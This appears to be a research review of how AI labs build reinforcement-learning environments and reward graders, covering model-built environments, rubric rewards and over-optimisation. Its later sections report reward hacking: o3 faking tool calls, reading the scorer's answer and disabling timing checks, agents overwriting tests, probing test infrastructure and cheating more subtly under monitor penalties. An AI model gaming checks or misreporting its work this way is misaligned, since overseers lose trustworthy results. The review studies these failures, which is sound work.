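Spending figures come from press reports and cover different things. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, though it may not have done so. ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion in 2025 on environments and human experts combined, rising to $8 billion by 2030. The Verge's *Feeding the machine* (2025) cites rough estimates of over $10 billion that year for training data of all kinds, but says there are no good statistics. Forbes estimates that Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, but there is no separate figure for environments, as EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* points out.

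Sellers' revenues are better evidence of growth. The Information reported that annualized revenue at Fleet, which sells copies of business software for training, grew from $1 million to more than $60 million within about a year. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% of that came from companies that develop foundation models. These figures come from a financial document obtained by The Information, which *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) summarized for Chinese readers.

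Compute still costs far more. Barber and Denain cite a projection of around $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026.

If models were taking over making tasks, one might expect the share of spending that goes to people to fall. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be roughly $400 million for those six months. Its gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and it expects 46% in 2027. Dagher adds that the company now spends more on model usage than on its own employees, though that comparison leaves out the contractors. These figures are consistent with a slow shift from people to models, but also with Mercor having negotiated better prices.

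None of these sources gives the number of expert hours spent per field, for fields of similar difficulty, in successive years. Those figures would settle whether the labour per field is falling. Total spending on experts can keep rising even if that labour falls, because laboratories keep adding fields and replacing tasks that their models have mastered.

### From unit tests to research taste

Mathematics is the easiest field to grade. Interviewees said that mathematics tasks were plentiful and that demand for them might be shrinking. One founder had also found that training on them transfers less well to other skills. In programming, developers have often written the tests already. Even so, Kourabi and Patel report that only 21,336 of the 450,000 code changes considered for SWE-rebench, a public collection of programming tasks, were usable, or about 5%. A neolab researcher also pointed out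 that some solutions that pass the tests involve much better engineering decisions than others.

Once somebody has built the office software, a grader can compare a finished spreadsheet with a reference copy or check whether a customer's record has changed. Barber and Denain found that demand for office software tasks was growing strongly, especially for long tasks that involve several programs.

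Grading professional work takes much more expert effort per task. UniPat, a Chinese data company, turned the judgements of medical, financial and legal experts into 3,213 cases with about 22 criteria each, or about 70,000 in all. Old business records are of limited help because they show what an employee did but seldom why, so builders have to go back to experts for the reasons.

In laboratory work, the main obstacles are cost and delay. Kourabi and Patel estimate that a single biological experiment costs hundreds to thousands of dollars and takes hours or days, while a model can attempt a programming task 64 times and have its attempts graded for very little money. At $500 an experiment, 64 attempts at one task would cost $32,000, and the 5.3 million attempts in DeepSeek's main experiment with R1 would cost more than $2.6 billion. Companies such as Periodic Labs, which is building an automated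 laboratory for this purpose, therefore test ideas in simulators first and run physical experiments only on the most promising ones.

A reward based on an experiment can be harder to game than one based on a rubric. In *The RL Environment Land Grab*, the investor Brian Zhan argues that environments made by people are "gameable by construction", because people supply opinions where an experiment supplies a measurement. This overstates the contrast, since a model can also exploit a badly designed experiment. But a field that is expensive to grade can still have a more trustworthy reward than contract drafting.

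Research taste, the ability to tell which questions and experiments are worth the effort, is probably harder to grade than any of these. The results of a good choice may take months to appear and depend on how well people carried out the work, and judging the choice also requires knowing what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Some other parts of AI research are easier to grade. Prime Intellect, a company that hosts open environments, has offered bounties for tasks such as training a small language model as fast as possible, which is graded essentially on time.

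AI research is the domain that matters most for speeding up research, and the interviews cover it least. According to Barber and Denain, laboratories build environments themselves partly because they have expertise in AI research and want to keep their training priorities confidential. The market for copies of Slack and Excel is therefore a poor guide to how far laboratories have got in training models to do their researchers' work.

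## Experiments in which models build training environments

According to the interviews, people did most of the work of building environments, and models helped, with uneven quality. Several research groups have instead had a language model write the tasks, the software and the checks, and then trained a second model on the result. Most of these experiments involve agents that use software tools to look up and change records, so they are a better test of whether models can mass-produce environments than of whether models can bring reinforcement learning into a new field.

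### From a website's name to a working environment

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to build Agent World Model, one of the best-documented systems, which they describe in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. People supplied the names of 100 popular websites, and GPT-5 expanded these into descriptions of 1,000 applications, such as online shops. A classifier removed applications where users mostly read, such as news sites, because the agent in training has to create and change records. A similarity filter removed near-duplicates, and a limit on each category kept shops from dominating the collection.

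GPT-5 then wrote ten tasks for each application before any of the software existed. A task for the shop might be to cancel one item in a named customer's order and refund its price. Each task had to include all the necessary details and be possible without clicking on anything. The 10,000 tasks served as the specification for the software.

GPT-5 then designed the database tables that the tasks needed. To fill them, it worked out what each task presupposed and invented matching records. A task to cancel part of an order, for example, requires an existing order. The average application has 18.5 tables and 129 records.

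The agent reads and changes the database only by calling tools, such as one that lists a customer's orders. GPT-5 first planned the tools, including their inputs and outputs, and then wrote their code. Early trials had shown that one application could need more than 3,000 lines, which was hard to write without a plan. The applications averaged 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code.

For each task, GPT-5 also wrote code that compares the database before and after an attempt. In the shop, this code might check for a cancelled item and a refund of the right amount. GPT-5 then reads the comparison and a record of the attempt, and gives a reward of 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 otherwise.

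The pipeline ran each component as GPT-5 produced it. If one crashed, the pipeline sent the error message and the faulty code back to GPT-5 to fix, up to five times. More than 85% of the components worked on the first attempt. The whole process cost about 57 cents per application. A human-built copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, but it includes a visual interface, while these applications have only tools and a database.

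This kind of repair catches code that crashes, but misses code that runs and does the wrong thing. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 inspect 100 of the applications, it reported bugs in 74 of them. Many were minor, such as a tool that failed when given an empty value, but bugs blocked 14% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found bugs in 83 of the applications and reported that 11.5% of the tasks were blocked.

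### What the trained models gained

Wang and colleagues trained three small open Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on 526 of the applications. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 64 tasks, which required 1,024 separate copies of the software. The team then tested the models on three benchmarks that it had not used to build the environments. BFCLv3 tests whether a model calls software functions correctly, τ²-bench simulates customer service, and MCP-Universe uses real online services such as maps and financial data.

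The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, along with two alternatives that the team also tested.

| Training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
| Applications simulated by GPT-5 | 52.5 | 31.3 | 6.2 |
| EnvScaler | 36.8 | 39.4 | 5.6 |
| Agent World Model | 65.9 | 33.5 | 11.2 |

The other two models also improved on all three benchmarks, by half a point to ten points. The number of applications mattered a great deal. Training on only ten made the smallest model much worse, probably because it overfit to them. Training on 100 improved it substantially, and training on 526 improved it further. This makes cheap generation valuable, since few laboratories would pay people to build 500 applications for one kind of skill.

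The 12-point gain on BFCLv3 is less impressive than it looks. The score rose from 53.6 to 80.3 on the questions that need the fewest function calls, but only from 43.9 to 45.0 on those that need the most. The training tasks usually took several steps, so if the model had mainly learned to carry out long tasks, one would expect a larger gain on the questions that need many calls. Wang and colleagues had also adapted the benchmarks to the type of tool interface their environments use, so part of the gain may come from practice with that interface.

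### Other ways to make an application

In *EnvScaler*, Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) had a model infer which application each task in existing collections belonged to. Models then wrote 191 applications and about 7,000 scenarios, each with its own data, task and checking code. To test each application, one model called its tools 100 times without seeing the code, sometimes with deliberately bad requests, while another read the code and judged whether each response was right. The pipeline discarded applications that passed fewer than 85% of these tests.

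The learners were again small Qwen3 models, which first imitated about 9,000 attempts by a 30-billion-parameter model and then trained by reinforcement learning. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on the multi-turn part of BFCLv3 rose from 28.9 to 37.0 after imitation and to 41.9 after both stages. Reinforcement learning alone raised it to 37.6, so the model could learn about as much from its own attempts as from a stronger model's. The smallest learner, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained only 2.4 points from reinforcement learning alone. Song and colleagues think small models explore too poorly to learn much from an environment.

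Wang and colleagues got a very different result when they tested the same trained model on the same part of BFCLv3. They measured 43.9 before EnvScaler's training and 45.0 after it. The untrained model scored 15 points higher in their set-up than in Song and colleagues', which is more than either team gained on BFCLv3 from its own training. Differences of a few points between these systems therefore mean very little.

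EnvScaler did better than Agent World Model on τ²-bench, and Wang and colleagues suspect that EnvScaler's source tasks overlapped with the benchmark. A simpler possible explanation is that EnvScaler's training included conversations with a simulated customer, which τ²-bench requires and Agent World Model leaves out.

AutoForge, another pipeline, builds environments from the documentation of existing tools. Wang and colleagues report that it has produced ten, which they could not test because its developers have not released them. Du, Gong and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and ByteDance, built CodeGym, which turns programming problems into environments for tool use. They reason that running code has much the same structure as many real workflows.

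A model can also simulate the application, as in Simia, with no program behind it. When the agent asks for a customer's orders, the model generates a plausible list. This could matter a good deal for new domains, because a model can simulate a hospital's record system without anyone writing one. But the model may contradict its earlier output, and every step of every attempt needs another call to it. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to simulate applications with the same tasks and tools as their programmed ones, and the results were erratic. The 8-billion-parameter model gained about 5 points on τ²-bench and lost a little on the other two benchmarks, while the 14-billion-parameter model lost 5 points on τ²-bench and gained on the others. The programmed applications gave more consistent gains, though the team had less reason to tune the rival approach carefully.

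DeepSeek created thousands of programmed environments to train its V3.2 model as a general agent, according to Wang and colleagues. It presumably found them worth the computing power, but it has not released the environments or the pipeline that produced them, so outsiders cannot repeat the work or measure how much it contributed to the model. Alibaba's Tongyi group described a similar pipeline for training by imitation.

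### When checking becomes the constraint

Even at 57 cents an application, the cost of environments in many fields has shifted elsewhere rather than nearly disappeared, as some invented but plausible figures illustrate.

Suppose an expert needs eight hours to write a good task, and a laboratory has 4,000 hours of expert time, enough for 500 tasks. Now suppose a model drafts the tasks, an expert checks one draft an hour, and a quarter of the drafts are good enough to keep. The experts can then check 4,000 drafts and keep 1,000. Checking a draft is eight times as fast as writing a task, but the laboratory gets only twice as many tasks because its experts check an average of four drafts for each one they keep.

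In general:

gain = hours to write a task × share of drafts kept ÷ hours to check a draft

Here that is 8 × 0.25 ÷ 1 = 2. Drafting ten times as fast would not raise the yield, because the experts are already fully occupied. If half the drafts were good, the yield would rise to 2,000. If each check instead took four hours, perhaps because the expert had to solve the task from scratch, the yield would fall to 250, and the laboratory would do better to write the tasks by hand.

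Agent World Model avoids this problem by skipping expert review of each task and tolerating the faults. This works better than one might expect. A task that a bug has made impossible mostly just wastes computing power, but a check that rewards the wrong outcome does more harm because the model learns to produce that outcome.

Even without experts, checking can be the largest expense. EnvScaler's applications cost about $1.02 each, including 77 cents for 100 rounds of testing. Even after this testing, GPT-5.1 inspected a sample for Wang and colleagues and judged that bugs blocked 57% of EnvScaler's tasks. This may be partly because EnvScaler builds the tools first and then looks for tasks, whereas Agent World Model writes the tasks first and then builds the tools they need.

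How much a laboratory needs experts depends on the field. A simulated shop only has to be internally consistent to be useful for training, and comparing two database states gives good evidence of whether the agent cancelled an order. A contract, however, has to be sound under real law, and a draft task can run perfectly even though its reference answer is legally wrong. Someone who knows the law has to catch that error, so the laboratory must again pay for hours of checking.

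### Building for a known weakness

A laboratory can also get more from each environment by building only what the learner needs. In *TRACE*, Kang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) had an agent attempt tasks in an existing environment, then used a language model to compare its successes with its failures and identify missing skills. A skill qualified if its absence accounted for at least 10% of the failures and was at least 20 percentage points more common in failures than in successes. In customer service, four skills qualified, including checking the preconditions for an action before taking it.

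For each missing skill, a model wrote a new environment that kept the original's tools and made success depend mainly on that skill. Kang and colleagues trained a small add-on to the agent in each environment, then trained a switch that selects among the add-ons as the agent works.

This raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench from 32.9% to 48.2%. Reinforcement learning directly on the target environment reached 37.8%, and training on Agent World Model's environments reached 38.4%. The 38.4% result is a useful outside check on Agent World Model because a competing team measured it. Training on a single targeted environment reached 40.3%, only three more tasks out of 164 than training on Agent World Model's broad collection.

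On SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models fix software bugs, the same model's score rose from 26% to 41%, while the best competing method reached 32.6%. This result is cleaner because Kang and colleagues diagnosed the weaknesses on a separate set of problems.

The stronger model, Qwen3.6-27B, gained 9.1 points on τ²-bench and 5.2 on SWE-bench Verified, while the older model gained about 15 on each. But Qwen3.6-27B also had fewer failures left to fix, and the gap is much smaller when gains are measured as a share of the tasks each model used to fail: 18% versus 23% for the older model on τ²-bench, and 16% versus 20% on SWE-bench Verified. Two models are too few to show how this pattern would continue at the frontier.

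Two later systems also adapt existing environments to the learner. *EnvHarness* (2026) adds a software layer that changes how an environment behaves but keeps its original grader. It raised scores by up to 9 points on tasks held out from training. On SWE-bench Verified, it kept improving the agent as the number of environments grew, while the benefit from both real and newly generated environments levelled off. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) rewrites tasks for agents that work in a terminal, making them harder, easier or simply different depending on the agent's current ability. It has to rewrite the instructions, reference solution and tests together, because changing one alone can make the task impossible to grade.

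All three systems start from an existing environment. TRACE needs one in which the agent can fail, and EnvHarness reuses the original environment's grader. The systems can make training more productive in a domain where reinforcement learning already works, but they don't help build a domain's first environment.

### Models that build for themselves

In Agent World Model and EnvScaler, a stronger model built the environments for a weaker one. It is less obvious how a model could teach itself this way, because it would have to set problems it cannot yet reliably solve and still know the answers.

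*Learning to Build the Environment* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that writing a procedure is often easier than carrying it out. A model can write a correct program to find the shortest route through a network and still make mistakes when it works through a large network in words. The program can then generate any number of new problems and grade the model's answers. For other tasks, answers are hard to find but easy to check.

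EvoEnv starts from ten example environments. A single model alternates between writing new environments and solving problems from those already accepted. A candidate first has to pass mechanical tests, such as giving the same problem each time it starts from the same random seed. The model then reviews the code three times, and one objection excludes the candidate. Finally, the model tries eight problems from the candidate and has to solve some but not all. The reward for writing environments is highest when the model solves about 30% of the problems, and novelty earns a bonus. The system retires each environment after a fixed amount of use.

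After 100 training steps, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average score across eight tests of mathematics, science and programming rose from 72.4 to 74.8. Two other models gained 3.9 and 2.2 points. These gains are small, but training Qwen3-4B-Thinking on a fixed public set of mathematics problems instead lowered its average to 64.8, and training it on a fixed set of hand-made environments lowered it to 69.2.

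The reason seems to be that EvoEnv replaced tasks as the model mastered them, which is work that laboratories otherwise pay people to do. In a run with another Qwen3 model, the average score on the training problems fell from 0.88 to 0.61 because the new environments kept getting harder. Over the same period, the model's accuracy on 50 hand-made environments it had never seen rose from 72.4% to 80.4%. With a fixed set of environments, accuracy stayed near 72%.

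In *From Trainee to Trainer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model being trained designs much less of its environment. It learns to solve puzzles in which it must move several figures across a grid without letting them collide or fall into holes. People wrote the program that generates the puzzles. After each round of training, the model reads a summary of its failures and chooses new values for 24 numbers in that program, three for each of eight grid sizes, which control how common each size is and how difficult its puzzles are.

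The learner, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, trained on puzzles with two figures and was tested on puzzles with three or more. The untrained model found valid routes for 14.8% of three-figure puzzles. Training with fixed, randomly chosen settings raised this to 40.4%, and letting the model reset them between rounds raised it to 51.7%.

In the comparison most relevant to the forecast, Chen and colleagues repeated the training with the original, untrained model choosing the settings, and the learner reached only 45.2%. The trained model apparently chose better settings. In the first redesign, the untrained model dropped the larger grids entirely, while the trained model kept some of every size and concentrated on those the learner could just manage.

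However, that 6.5-point difference is sensitive to the prompt. When the prompt for the redesign included full details of the training method, the result dropped to 38.8%, worse than with random settings. This change in the prompt affected the score about twice as much as the choice of designer did. Chen and colleagues had also picked the best of six prompt designs by their scores on the test puzzles, with the trained model as designer, which probably favoured that model in the comparison. They say in their introduction that the small model beat much larger commercial models as a designer, but the scores they report for those models appear to come from solving the puzzles, not from designing.

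### Whether anyone has closed the loop

For the forecast to come true, models must write environments that improve a model already among the best, the improvement must reach new fields, and the improved model must then build better environments than its predecessor did.

The largest gains came when stronger models helped train weaker ones. GPT-5 wrote the tasks and judged the attempts for much weaker models, and EnvScaler's models also learned by imitating a larger one. This is useful to a company trying to catch up, but the leading laboratory has no stronger model to learn from. EvoEnv's gains of two to four points are better evidence of what that laboratory could expect, although they come from models with at most 8 billion parameters.

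There is decent evidence that the gains carry over to unfamiliar applications. Song and colleagues ranked their environments by similarity to those in BFCLv3 and found little difference between training on the most similar half and training on the least similar half. The evidence for transfer between subjects is more mixed. About two thirds of the environments EvoEnv generated in one run involved number theory, yet Qwen3-4B-Thinking gained 5 points on a graduate-level science test and 4 on a programming test. But the 8-billion-parameter model from another family gained half a point in science and lost 1.5 in programming.

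These experiments covered tool use, mathematics and programming, which all had working training environments already. None of them produced a usable grader for a field that lacked one, so they did not extend reinforcement learning to new domains in the full sense.

Chen and colleagues' comparison is the most direct evidence on whether the improved model builds better environments. Some further evidence comes from EvoEnv, where the share of the model's candidate environments that passed a test for sufficient variety rose from 42% to 63% between the first and last ten steps of one run. But EvoEnv rewards the model for writing valid environments, so the training was meant to produce this improvement, which is different from a model building better environments because it has become better at reasoning. The pass rate also measures only whether an environment works, and a working environment may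 still teach very little. A stricter test would be to train two fresh copies of the original model, one on the early environments and one on the late ones, and compare how much they learn.

Wang and colleagues' comparison of builders has a similar limitation, because it covers the quality of the environments but not how much a learner gains from them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote application code that passed 99% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-5 and 77% for an open Qwen3.5 model. Better models therefore seem to be more dependable builders.

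Two experiments have thus run a small loop between building environments and training in them, one for 100 training steps and the other for three rounds. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for self-improving AI, sets a higher standard, requiring agents and environments to keep improving each other. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as something environments should do, and Wang and colleagues leave it to future work. Neither experiment gives any sign that gains grow from round to round, as the forecast of acceleration requires. Both also relied on people to choose a kind of problem whose answers a short program can check.

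## Experiments in which models write or act as the reward

Most paid work has no answer that a short program can check. To train a model to give medical advice or draft contracts, a laboratory needs a grader that can assess prose. The forecast assumes models can help supply one.

A model can write or act as the reward in three ways. It can write grading code, which then runs without the model. It can write a rubric, which a model then applies to each attempt. Or it can judge attempts directly, by scoring each one or picking the better of two. Researchers often call a language model that does either a generative reward model. Grading code takes little compute to run and is consistent, but it can only score what a program can measure. A model can judge any text, though it may reward the wrong things.

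Training against almost any grader raises that grader's score, so these experiments are only as good as their other measures of success.

### Reward code for robots

Robotics researchers usually write rewards that give partial credit, because a simulated hand that moves at random would almost never turn a cup. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write these rewards instead. GPT-4 received the simulator's source code and a description of the task, and wrote 16 candidate reward functions. The software trained a robot on each. GPT-4 then read how the parts of the best reward had changed during training, and wrote 16 new versions. Each run had five rounds, and five separate runs produced 400 candidates per task.

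The benchmarks came with their own measures of success, such as whether the cup had turned. By those measures, GPT-4's rewards matched or beat the ones written by the tasks' designers on 24 of 29 tasks, even though the training settings had been tuned to suit the designers' rewards. Eureka also used those measures to choose among GPT-4's candidate rewards, so the comparison is not fully independent. More importantly, GPT-4 was writing rewards for goals that people had already defined, and in law or medicine, defining the goal is much of the difficulty.

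### Scoring a medical answer

Suppose someone asks about a calf that became swollen and painful after a long flight. The criteria below are invented, but the weights come from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

| Criterion | Importance | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the possibility of a blood clot | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Advises seeing a doctor the same day | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
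| Says that chest pain or breathlessness is an emergency | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Explains that long flights raise the risk | Optional | 0.3 | Yes |
| Avoids suggesting a leg massage | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes |

A judge model answers yes or no for each criterion. The answer earns 3.2 of a possible 3.9 points, so its reward is 0.82. If it had also suggested a massage, it would have earned 2.3 points, for a reward of 0.59. HealthBench, a test of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, subtracts points for harmful content and divides by the total of the positive weights alone. Under that rule, the two answers would score 0.77 and 0.47, so the bad advice would lower the reward more.

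Gunjal and colleagues had models write rubrics of 7 to 20 items for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, working from reference answers. GPT-4o-mini judged the attempts, and the learner was a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. In one experiment they trained it on HealthBench questions with different kinds of reward and tested it on 1,000 others:

- a direct score from the judge: 23.9%
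- a score from a judge that also saw a reference answer: 31.7%
- a model-written rubric, made without reference answers: 32.0%
- the physicians' rubrics: 34.8%
- a model-written rubric, made with reference answers: 35.9%

So a model could write rubrics about as useful as the physicians' if it had a good answer to work from. But GPT-4o-mini also graded the test, and the learner may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with known answers, is a better check. Rubric training beat direct scoring there by up to 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

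In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that open-ended questions lead to vague rubrics. Carelessly narrowing the questions adds references to things that do not exist, so every attempt fails and the learner gets no signal.

### Fiction, law and finance

The best evidence that the work itself improved comes from short stories, because people judged them. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using a frozen copy of it as the judge. The learner wrote eight stories for each prompt. The judge compared every pair on one criterion at a time, and a story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Every 100 steps, the researchers added a criterion and gave it half the weight. They added criteria because, in trials with only one, the stories kept improving on it while their overall quality peaked around step 100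 and then declined.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's to the original's 70.5% of the time. They did not rate stories from a model trained on a fixed rubric, so the evidence for changing the criteria comes only from model judges. GPT-5.2 preferred the full method's stories to the original model's 73.9% of the time. It preferred stories from a version trained with pairwise comparisons but a fixed rubric 69.6% of the time, and that version did slightly better on another writing test. Most of the gain in fiction therefore seems to come from comparing stories instead of scoring them.

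The method also improved the HealthBench score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric with absolute scores. This result is weaker evidence than the human ratings, because the researchers derived their 13 training criteria from HealthBench's rubrics.

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to law and finance. They trained small Qwen3 models against a range of graders and had three frontier models mark the results. Gemma 4 26B came within one point of the best grader on average. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost 45 cents with Gemma, compared with $133 with Claude Opus 4.6 in the more thorough set-up used for the final marking.

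However, Gemma 4 26B and the much smaller Qwen3 8B agreed with the frontier models about equally well on hard medical answers, yet training with Qwen3 8B as the grader left the learner worse than no training. Plesner and colleagues do not explain the failure. One plausible reason is that they measured agreement on a fixed set of answers, while training moves the learner towards answers its grader overrates. The frontier models also applied the same rubrics, so comparing grades with theirs could reveal a grader's mistakes but not a rubric that left out something important.

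### How training reinforces a flaw

The training software reinforces a successful exploit just as it would a good answer. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts at a hard programming task fail without cheating, and one passes by overwriting the test. GRPO gives the exploit a weight of +3.87. If eight legitimate attempts had also passed, the weight would have been only +0.88. Training therefore reinforces exploits most strongly on tasks the model cannot yet do, and laboratories have to keep adding such tasks as their models improve.

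An exploit also has to occur before training can reinforce it. One that occurs in one attempt in 10,000 would still occur about 530 times in a run as long as DeepSeek's main R1 experiment. A model that is better at programming can carry out exploits that a weaker one can't, so a grader that was safe for one generation of models may fail with the next.

Rubrics have less clear-cut flaws, such as a judge that is too lenient. In the swollen calf example, such a judge might accept "get help if it gets worse" as a warning about chest pain, which would raise the reward from 0.82 to 1. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Every 25 training steps, three frontier models rechecked the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met, and a credit counted as false if all three rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini as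 the grader in medicine, the share of false credit rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The HealthBench score of the model trained with the weaker grader peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the stronger grader kept improving.

Larger learners did not exploit the weak grader more. Models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all began near 39% and rose by about 25 points. This may be because the flaws took little skill to exploit. The graders mostly erred by giving credit to answers that met half of a two-part criterion, implied a claim without stating it, or were only on roughly the right topic.

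Even with the stronger grader, frontier models preferred the trained model's answers when they saw the rubric but the original model's when they didn't. This is more worrying for the whole approach than the first finding. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Many criteria reward an answer for mentioning something, so longer answers with more claims tend to score well. A higher HealthBench score is therefore weak evidence of better medical advice.

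### Over-optimisation in o3

After o3's release, Nathan Lambert described its oddities in Interconnects as over-optimisation, which happens when the optimiser is stronger than the environment or reward it learns from. In simulated robotics, he had once seen this make a running animal turn cartwheels. In chatbots trained on predicted human preferences, it produced gibberish. He thought that in models like o3 it left performance on tasks intact but made the models stranger and worse at explaining themselves.

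OpenAI's o3 described actions it had never taken. Lambert, who does not work at OpenAI, guessed that a grader had sometimes accepted a fake tool call as a real one, and that training had then reinforced the faking. He also guessed that OpenAI might have made heavy use of model judges.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives firmer figures. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of mostly software tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often, or in at least 30% of runs, on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program found and returned the correct answer that the scorer had already computed, and disabled the step that made the timing accurate. When METR asked whether such a plan followed the user's intentions, o3 answered no all ten times. METR knew of only one comparable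 case among its human testers, who were paid for high scores.

o3 could therefore fake even a program's speed, one of the easiest things to measure in AI research.

### How often current models cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines these figures with others from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

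| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order near the top is uncertain. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself. Its definition of cheating covers more than fooling a scorer. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a file another team was using.

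Other tests have found much more cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking puzzles. The models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating methods such as looking up published solutions. All five frontier models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cyber tasks cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Hacking puzzles may invite cheating because the goal is to break into things. But Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, also found that 33% of agents cheated after being told that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted.

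The strongest models can behave well on ordinary tasks and still cheat often when the set-up encourages it. None of these tests measures cheating during training, the kind that corrupts the reward. A low cheating rate could come from better graders or from separate training against cheating, and the tests cannot distinguish between these causes.

### What reduces cheating

Hiding the tests is an obvious defence against cheating, but its effect is hard to isolate. o3 cheated much more on RE-Bench, possibly because it could read the whole scoring function there, but METR points out that those tasks may also have been harder and used different supporting software.

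Better graders help, as Mahmoud and colleagues found in medicine, though about a fifth of the new credit was still false. Using several graders might help further. If three graders each accepted 20% of bad answers, a majority vote would accept about 10% if their mistakes were independent, and 20% if they all made the same mistakes. The actual rate may be closer to 20%, because Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak and strong graders failed in the same ways and in nearly the same proportions. They used their panel of three graders only for evaluation and did not test it as a training reward.

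They also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the learner answer with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers became under the same model without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the learner internalizes the rubric's criteria. In all four training runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the frontier models rated the learner highest, so a laboratory could use it to decide when to stop training.

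Using a second model to detect cheating has had mixed results. In METR's small comparison on an older Claude model, a monitor model found four of the five known cheating runs, and a search for suspiciously high scores found three. Vaid found that 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat. METR warns that penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat more subtly, and suggests fixing the scoring code instead.

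Telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect. Such instructions worked better in Kouremetis's tests a year later, where the strictest ones cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more when told not to, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test infrastructure.

Human audits are the most trusted check, but they tend to be small. Two experts reviewed 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts for Plesner and colleagues and found no errors, which is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. A random sample is also a poor way to find exploits. Auditing the criteria a learner has only just begun to satisfy would be better, because much of the credit for newly met criteria is false.

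### Whether checking is easier than doing

Optimists argue that models can train on almost anything because recognizing good work is easier than producing it. Motwani and colleagues tested this by having a model write several stories and pick the best one. GPT-5.2 rated the chosen story above a single randomly sampled one more than half the time, even when the model chose between only two. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the bigger of two models.

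This is evidence, but the standard is low. Their definition requires only that the chosen story be better on average than a random one, so a judge slightly better than chance would pass. Training tests a judge much harder than choosing among a few stories does, because the learner has thousands of steps in which to find the judge's mistakes.

The medical results also suggest that this approach is limited by the supply of reference answers. Models trained with Gunjal and colleagues' judge did much better when the judge had a reference answer, and models wrote better rubrics when they had one too. Checking an answer against a good one is easy, but someone has to produce the good one first. Experts have already done this for routine medical questions, while nobody has for an open research problem. METR notes that even on tasks with automatic scores, telling a clever optimization from a brittle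 trick often takes specialist knowledge.

Checking work is probably much easier than doing it in fields where experts agree and the criteria are concrete, such as whether an answer lists a drug's side effects. Even expert raters of fiction agree only moderately, but comparing pairs of stories still produced work that people preferred.

### Whether skill carries over

Rewards that models write or provide would matter less if training on mathematics and code also made models better at everything else. OpenAI's Deep Research team saw some transfer, but DeepSeek's reasoning stage improved general helpfulness only slightly, and EvoEnv's gains outside mathematics varied by model. Motwani and colleagues report that the gap between checkable and open-ended work has widened as laboratories have scaled up training on checkable tasks, which would be unlikely if transfer were strong.

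Combining automatic checks with rubrics may work best. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an experiment in which using automatic checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open questions gave better results than using either alone. The GPQA-Diamond result suggests that rubric training can also help on tests with checkable answers.

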